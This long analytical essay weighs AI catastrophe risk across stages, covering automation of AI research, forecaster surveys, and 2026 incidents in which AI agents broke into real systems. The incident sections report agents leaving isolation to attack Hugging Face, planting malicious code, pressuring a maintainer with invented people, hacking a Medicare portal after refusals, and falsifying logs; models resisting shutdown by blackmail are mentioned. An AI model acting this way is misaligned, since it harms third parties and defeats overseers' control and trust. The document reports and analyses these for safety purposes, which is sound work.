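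This differs from the young-AI argument because the AI doesn't have to be desperate and can take its time if nobody stops it. Kendiukhov cites several blunders at AI companies as support, including a bug at OpenAI that, while the team slept, rewarded a model for producing obscene text. These show that capable people make elementary mistakes. But the team could correct that bug when they woke up, whereas the virus in Kendiukhov's example would require many people to ignore a visible danger for months.

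One reader objected that a disaster caused by incompetent AIs might halt AI development before everyone died. That development needs chip factories, working laboratories and reliable software. If AIs filled the internet with scams and faulty code, they might make it almost unusable and stop their own progress. This is a good reason to doubt that incompetence would lead to extinction, but people could still suffer enormously before AI development stopped.

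Kendiukhov's argument is most useful for choosing precautions. Securing a model's files, following existing safety rules and acting on staff complaints might do little against a superintelligence, but they could defeat a mediocre AI and take few resources. Another reader suggested that the same question explains much of the disagreement about alignment, with optimists pointing to methods that could work and pessimists doubting that hurried organisations would use them properly.

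### How much AI research does AI already do?

Young AI would have to improve itself, so the share of AI research that AI can do is an important sign of how close it is to doing so. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. But it said "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

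In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works without any human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

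Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for making such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is large enough that it is probably real, but other companies may measure differently, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 26 per cent.

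OpenAI's November report also describes rapid growth. According to Infobae, the estimated success rate of its agents on tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. The average researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's public prices. Each researcher's agents did 5.7 working days' worth of activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. When OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer its latest internal model or a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, 27 chose the latest model.

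The same report suggests that people still had most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Several complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. One, however, had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

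Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this ability directly for the research group Epoch AI. They asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, even though the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers only one technique, so the models might do better on another. But it fits OpenAI's finding that AI can do much of the work of research before it can supply the best ideas.

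### Has the pace of progress doubled?

More code and more agents do not guarantee faster progress. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier reports had pointed to a single jump in progress from one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, rather than a lasting change.

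METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled was less reassuring. It was based on an examination of Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff involved supported the estimate, though they would not have been surprised if progress had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to 80,000 Hours, they ruled out extra computing power as the main explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

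Even if both central estimates are right, Anthropic may not have crossed its threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8. The estimates are so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above or below 2. Outsiders cannot properly check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

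The evidence is still better than what came before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. By November, METR thought this acceleration was happening.

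### Would the acceleration keep itself going?

A company can work twice as fast without being in a feedback loop. If Anthropic worked twice as fast for ten years, it would make twenty years' worth of progress at its earlier pace without having an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no more people or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

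Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × *g* × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

where *g* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while the effort spent on research has also tripled. They put the last term at about 6.5. The threshold for *g* is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

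Suppose, for example, that researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. The next doubling is harder and takes twice as much research effort to make at the same pace. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the effective effort, so the AI supplies the whole increase. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been only about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise effective effort by about half, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computers.

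They concluded in September that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback loop was getting stronger. They based their 9 per cent figure on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they stress that the calculation is very rough. METR's later finding does not contradict it. Extra computing power may not explain why Anthropic sped up, but the company was still adding computers, so nobody has observed what would happen if it stopped adding them.

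Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop as AI improves. Agents may write code a hundred times faster but still have to wait for experiments to run, for more data, or for a person with good judgement to choose among their results. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is concerning, but a company may not notice a bottleneck until it reaches it. The shortage of research taste at OpenAI could plausibly be one.

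Cunningham and colleagues also consider AI that becomes better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Such a system might improve itself quickly but remain poor at understanding people or running a power station. It would fit Turchin and Denkenberger's description of a young AI that chooses brutal methods because it lacks the knowledge for subtler ones.

### Does any present system count as young AI?

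As of late 2026, no publicly known system fits the whole description. The leading models' abilities are too uneven, and people still set the research direction and supply most of the central ideas. Company leaders and commentators have begun to use stronger language. A personal blog post, *2027*, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He was describing researchers and models working together, which is still some way from a model that improves itself.

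The requirement that an early AI system fight for its survival fits current models worst of all. Companies give their models electricity, computers and regular improvements, and there is no good evidence that any model has formed a lasting plan to survive being replaced. In tests, some models have used blackmail or hacking to avoid being shut down, but a model can do that within one task without having any goal that extends beyond it.

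A company together with its models is a closer match. In 2021, Turchin described "self-improving organizations", which still involve people, as a step towards self-improving AI. Such an organisation faces the time pressure that he and Denkenberger had attributed to young AI, because a rival may overtake it, and it may therefore take risks it would otherwise avoid. But its leaders are people, and governments can regulate them or help rival companies agree to slow down.

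The description would fit a model better if the model kept the same aims across tasks and could influence its successor. The second condition is already partly met, because AI agents launch training runs and write code for new models. Developers therefore have good reason to test for lasting aims now, while a model that had them might still be bad at hiding them.

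## What have real incidents shown, and did they serve as warnings?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, sometimes on human instructions and sometimes without them. All the cases involved general-purpose models, and none caused mass harm. They are evidence of what systems well short of superintelligence can already do, and of how people react when something goes wrong.

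### Spying with an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its models, and two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

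This was misuse, because people chose the victims and Claude did work they wanted done. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work in an operation, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders do not have the records to check it.

Spies usually want their victims' computers to keep working so that there is information to steal. A catastrophe would have required attackers who wanted to disable essential services, had access to far more of them, and could cause damage that took weeks or months to repair. The attackers' lack of destructive intent is the least reassuring of these obstacles, because a state that breaks into a chemical company to read its files could later use the same access for sabotage.

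### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents that should have had no access to the internet or to one another gained access to both, then attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

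OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

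Many of these agents were working on tasks that had no permitted solution. They soon found a way to calculate the secret answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI later explained that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

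The attack was misaligned behaviour, since nobody had asked for it and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, and one hesitated but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

The agents' behaviour also supports part of the argument about instrumental goals. They collected passwords and gained access that might be useful later, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. But Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI would do such things to survive and gain power, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records.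 It was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have needed a goal that led them to attack essential services or weapons, and a way to keep running after OpenAI tried to stop them. Their activity on Hugging Face fell once many of the test runs had ended. Their access to OpenAI's own computers is more worrying, because an AI that controlled its developer's systems might be able to stop people from shutting it down.

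### Tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

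In the most harmful case, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually identified the system as real, but this never led it to stop.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public library of software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

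Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That fairly describes how the models accidentally reached real computers, but it is less convincing as a description of what Opus 4.7 did next. A correct network setting would have protected the company, but it would not have corrected the fault in the model, which was willing to continue.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found similar behaviour the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 attempts by Mythos 5 and one of the 35 by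 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious action was an agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the person who approved changes to the project, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It also found that some of its instructions had wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

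About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 at Anthropic. AISI repeated one difficult challenge with open internet access and included failed attempts in its count, while Anthropic searched many kinds of test and counted only successful break-ins, so the two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the models were. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office.

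A catastrophe would have required malicious, destructive code in software that essential services around the world relied on, and a slow recovery. The public library's automatic security removed Mythos 5's code, and a person caught the code in the British case. Such checks are weaker against an agent that keeps trying. If reviewers had a 95 per cent chance of catching each malicious change, independently of the others, an agent that submitted 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

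### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did the least damage, but it is in one way the most informative, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On 18 June 2026, during OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model, one of the company's agents was researching public spending on medicine. A statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent then broke in and obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

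This was misaligned behaviour during ordinary work. The agent had already been refused access, so it is less likely to have misunderstood its limits than an agent that attacks the wrong company in a hacking test. However, the model lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its public models, so the case does not show that a customer's agent would have done the same.

The breach took longer to discover than to carry out. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. They emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and government staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds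 that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

A statistics website cannot do much physical harm. A catastrophe would have needed a different target, such as the systems that run hospitals or electricity grids, and an agent that wanted to damage it or did not care whether it did. The delay would have mattered more then, because an agent with a dangerous plan might have had 12 weeks to carry it out.

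### How much can these cases tell us?

Four of the five cases arose inside organisations that were testing AI, usually without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the hacking test. However, a company that ran 100 times as many agents could still have as many incidents. OpenAI also expects downloadable models, which need not have such protections, to reach comparable abilities soon.

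None of the cases came close to causing mass deaths, so they cannot show that break-ins lead to them. They are also weak evidence of lasting hostile aims, since the agents' behaviour mostly followed from their immediate task. Nor do they show how common such behaviour is. Companies looked hardest at tests designed to provoke hacking, so the known cases are unusually extreme. Companies may also have missed incidents, because they can count only those that left records and that somebody found.

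### What makes an incident a warning?

A warning shot is an incident that causes survivable harm and leads people to reduce later risk. If early AI disasters serve as warning shots, they may make a later catastrophe less likely. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", but an incident has to meet several conditions before it reduces later risk.

An incident can serve as a warning only if somebody notices it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The monitoring system OpenAI later adopted would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but no such system was in place for these tests.

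Other incidents became easier to find after Hugging Face and OpenAI made the attack public. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its own records. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, agreed at that inquiry that Australia might never have discovered its breach without the company's email. A first warning is therefore valuable partly because it prompts people to look for other incidents. Such searches need accurate records, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined.

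For an incident to serve as a warning, people also have to know that AI was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic could establish this because they could read the records of the computers that ran the models. If criminals had used a downloaded model on their own machines, investigators might have found the stolen data without learning that AI had helped. After a man-made epidemic, investigators might not be able to tell from a sample of the virus whether its designer had asked a language model for advice. Misuse of narrow tools may therefore produce fewer recognised warnings than misbehaviour by a large company's agents, even if it does more harm.

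People then have to blame something they can fix. Several faults contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, including weak isolation, missing monitors, impossible tasks and training that had rewarded cheating. Isolation is the easiest to improve, but a company that fixed only that would still have agents inclined to cheat. If people instead decided that the fault was in every advanced AI, many would conclude that only a ban would help, and companies would resist a ban far more strongly than a new security rule. The diagnosis that is easiest to act on may therefore do the least to reduce the risk from more capable systems.

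Finally, people must act while they still remember the incident. How strongly they react does not seem to depend on the size of the harm. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than the Medicare breach, but the breach affected an institution that Australians value. It led to a government task force, and less than two weeks after Albanese announced it, OpenAI made an apology to a parliamentary inquiry, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes.

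### What had changed by December 2026?

The quickest response was to pause work. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it stopped training its strongest models for a time, because a research model had got limited access to the internet through a mistake in the system's settings.

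That second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted systems and found flaws the company had not known about. The pause therefore did more than signal concern, but the September incident shows that the repairs made after July had left gaps.

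The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

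In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal safety tests. This was a stronger response than a pause in training, because the company gave up a product. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A delay of a few weeks may be enough to correct a particular fault, but it gives governments and outside researchers little time to prepare for more capable models.

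Some company leaders argued for going more slowly. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could make it harder for a company to overlook signs like those of May. But having evaluators would not in itself slow any company down, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead.

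On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that an independent committee of each company's board would then review the audits. The monitoring is supposed to prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, so the accord addresses what happened that summer.

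The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies did follow up after the ceremony, agreeing on deadlines with the administration on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards and a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so there was not yet any proof of compliance.

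Legal action was slower. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was investigating several leading AI companies. Australia was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. It also planned to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Either country might still produce rules that outlast public interest in the incidents.

By December, the incidents had changed how companies monitored and isolated their agents much more than how fast they developed them. OpenAI now required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during training and tests that involved tools, and Information Age reported that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past misbehaviour. These changes make a repeat of July less likely, but they do much less to prevent an attack by a terrorist using a downloaded model. The incidents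 were therefore a useful warning about one early-stage danger and a weak one about others.

### Would accidents or lost jobs lead to a ban?

Companies and governments mostly treated the incidents of 2026 as reasons to develop AI more carefully rather than to stop. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that preventing small accidents might increase the risk of extinction, because people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI until they have seen it do harm. They suggested that it might be better to let accidents happen, then use one, or a near miss, to win support for a ban.

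In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the same journal, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred object that this proposal would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They doubt that this is permissible and point out that the original paper doesn't argue that it is.

The ethical objection is to allowing preventable accidents, so it does not rule out campaigning after an accident that people tried to prevent, as the relatives of crash victims do when they demand safer aircraft. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be credible when they use it to argue for a ban. The events of 2026 suggest that nobody needs to hold back on prevention to get warnings, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had safety staff and isolated test systems, and incidents happened anyway.

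Accidents may also be a poor way to get a ban. If one kills a few people, companies can call it a technical fault and promise to fix it. If one comes close to destroying humanity, the survivors may be unable to control the technology. Nobody can arrange an accident that is frightening enough to prompt a ban but not ruinous. There might also be no accident before a treacherous turn. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody and led to more security but no ban, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would expect.

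Their alternative is to use the anger that would follow if AI rapidly replaced many workers. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a fault in a program, and it would affect many people who have no interest in AI safety. Trade unions already know how to organise and could press several governments at once for an international ban. Small business owners might join them if AI threatened their income too.

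The job losses would have to be sudden. If they came gradually, some people would find other work, governments would calm the rest with small concessions, and many of the unemployed would blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

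This plan could make the world more dangerous before making it safer. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that skilled people who lose their jobs might be more willing to misuse AI, that voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and that tension between countries might raise the risk of nuclear war. They reply that slowing automation is probably not feasible. Even if it were, they argue, research would continue in private, and a sudden release of much stronger systems later could be worse.

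Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will not pay for ever more capable models unless the existing ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. The evidence so far is against them. By July 2026 companies had built agents that could carry out a coordinated attack on another firm, while total US payroll employment was still growing. Investors can fund a model for what they expect it to earn later.

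Sterri and Skjelbred consider their plan less objectionable than allowing accidents, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines. People accept this partly because automation tends to make almost everyone richer in the end. But a campaign to ban advanced AI would try to stop the process before many of those benefits arrived, and opposing a basic income would remove protection from people who lost their jobs in the meantime. The usual defence of automation therefore does not easily cover someone who wants workers to suffer so that they will protest.

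The plan would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan might fail if the public learned of this arrangement, which their journal article describes. If angry workers did win a ban, unions might distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, but they might also reject both, and humanity would then have gained time without making much progress on alignment.

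## How is the risk spread across the stages?

Suppose AI passes through three stages, narrow AI, young AI and mature AI, and each brings some chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. People face the danger of one stage only if they have survived the stages before it, so the chances do not simply add up. The total is one minus the chance of surviving every stage:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)

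Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of catastrophe from narrow, young and mature AI, each given that humanity has survived so far.

Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so this example uses invented figures of 2, 5 and 10 per cent. The chance of surviving all three stages is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 83.8 per cent, which leaves a total risk of 16.2 per cent. Eliminating the 2 per cent risk from narrow AI would lower the total to 14.5 per cent. The reduction is 1.7 points rather than 2 because some of the worlds that avoided catastrophe from narrow AI would still suffer one at a later stage.

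| Risk removed | Total risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | – |
| Narrow AI | 14.5% | 1.7 points |
| Young AI | 11.8% | 4.4 points |
| Mature AI | 6.9% | 9.3 points |

Early precautions do less good if the later stages are very dangerous. If later AI had a 95 per cent chance of destroying humanity, removing a 2 per cent risk from narrow AI would raise the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, because in 19 out of 20 cases where humanity avoided the early disaster, later AI would destroy it anyway. This is one reason people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky show little interest in early disasters.

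The figure for mature AI also has to allow for the possibility that no AI ever takes control. If the chance of a takeover were only 50 per cent, a 10 per cent risk from this stage would mean that one takeover in five ended in catastrophe.

### When an early disaster is also a warning

Many early disasters would leave survivors, who might then be more careful. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a survivable early disaster, and that it would halve the late risk from 10 per cent to 5. The expected late risk is then

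0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%

Preventing the disaster would therefore raise the late risk by one percentage point, from 9 per cent to 10. If the late catastrophe is extinction, that means 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, the same as a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 400 million. Someone who counted only expected deaths and trusted these figures would have to conclude that any smaller disaster was worth allowing.

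But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the disaster would halve the late risk. Halving may be too optimistic, since the incidents of 2026 led to better monitoring but only short pauses. A disaster could also exhaust governments or set them against one another. If a disaster were as likely to raise the late risk to 15 per cent as to lower it to 5, the expected late risk would be 10 per cent with or without the disaster.

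A precaution against the early disaster may also reduce the late risk directly. For example, better security at an AI company makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model and harder for a misaligned model to escape. If the precaution cut the late risk from 10 per cent to 9, that would make up for losing the warning that the disaster would have given, and people would also have avoided the disaster. People might also learn much of the same lesson from a near miss that killed nobody.

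The example shows that preventing an early disaster can reduce total risk by less than it seems to, but this is no reason to welcome an early disaster.

### What forecasters thought in 2020 and 2022

Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the available figures are people's judgements. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 whom they had approached in August 2020. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

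- One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs, trained by accident to seek influence, end up taking it from people.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a ruinous war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other scenarios" received 20 per cent. Although the medians were similar, individual researchers disagreed widely about how likely each scenario was. At least one researcher gave each scenario a probability of 70 per cent or more, while most gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. When Clarke and colleagues asked how confident people were on a scale from 0 to 6, the median answer was 2.

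A sudden takeover by one AI is clearly late-stage. War and misuse could involve anything from a narrow design tool to a superintelligence that obeys a dictator, and the survey did not distinguish between them, so the sum of the medians for war and misuse, a little over 20 per cent, is not an estimate of the early-stage share. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad. One of the organisers confirmed, in reply to a reader, that it was meant to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented if people had built one in time.

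The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, asked about severity instead. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

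| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction is about 6 per cent of their median forecast for catastrophe for 2030, and 25 per cent for 2100. For the superforecasters, the share rises from 1 to 18 per cent. Both groups therefore seem to have thought that early catastrophes were more likely than later ones to leave survivors, which would make sense if weaker AI caused the early ones. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe may have come from different people.

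The two groups had four months to persuade each other and were offered money for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier to do when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

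### What the newest surveys asked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers. It was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For five of these, it stayed above 10 per cent even if people took practical precautions.

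These numbers are much higher than those of 2022, mainly because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage. Most such events would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks. If 18 separate risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Few of the experts probably believed the chance was that high.

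The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a lower estimate from a different panel on a similar question. It surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 per cent by 2031. That is lower than the other study's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone, even though that study required 20,000 times as many deaths. Two differences in method may explain part of the gap. The other study used averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and it also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. Even allowing for these differences, it is very unlikely that both estimates are right.

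Participants most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. These are mostly early-stage pathways. An event that kills 50 people is far from a global catastrophe, but the answers suggest that forecasters expect the first serious harm to come from AI that is not superintelligent.

The panel also considered a catastrophe on the scale used in 2022, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how quickly AI progressed:

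| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid case, nine of the ten points fall after 2030, when AI would already be at least as good as the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Those nine points cannot all be counted as late-stage, because AI at that level might not be superintelligent or hold decisive power, and a terrorist in 2060 could still use an old model. The 0.08 per cent figure is the closest to a pure early-stage estimate, because AI in the slow case would still be an assistant in 2030. But it covers less than five years, and the chance of an early-stage catastrophe would keep accumulating if AI stayed at that level for decades.

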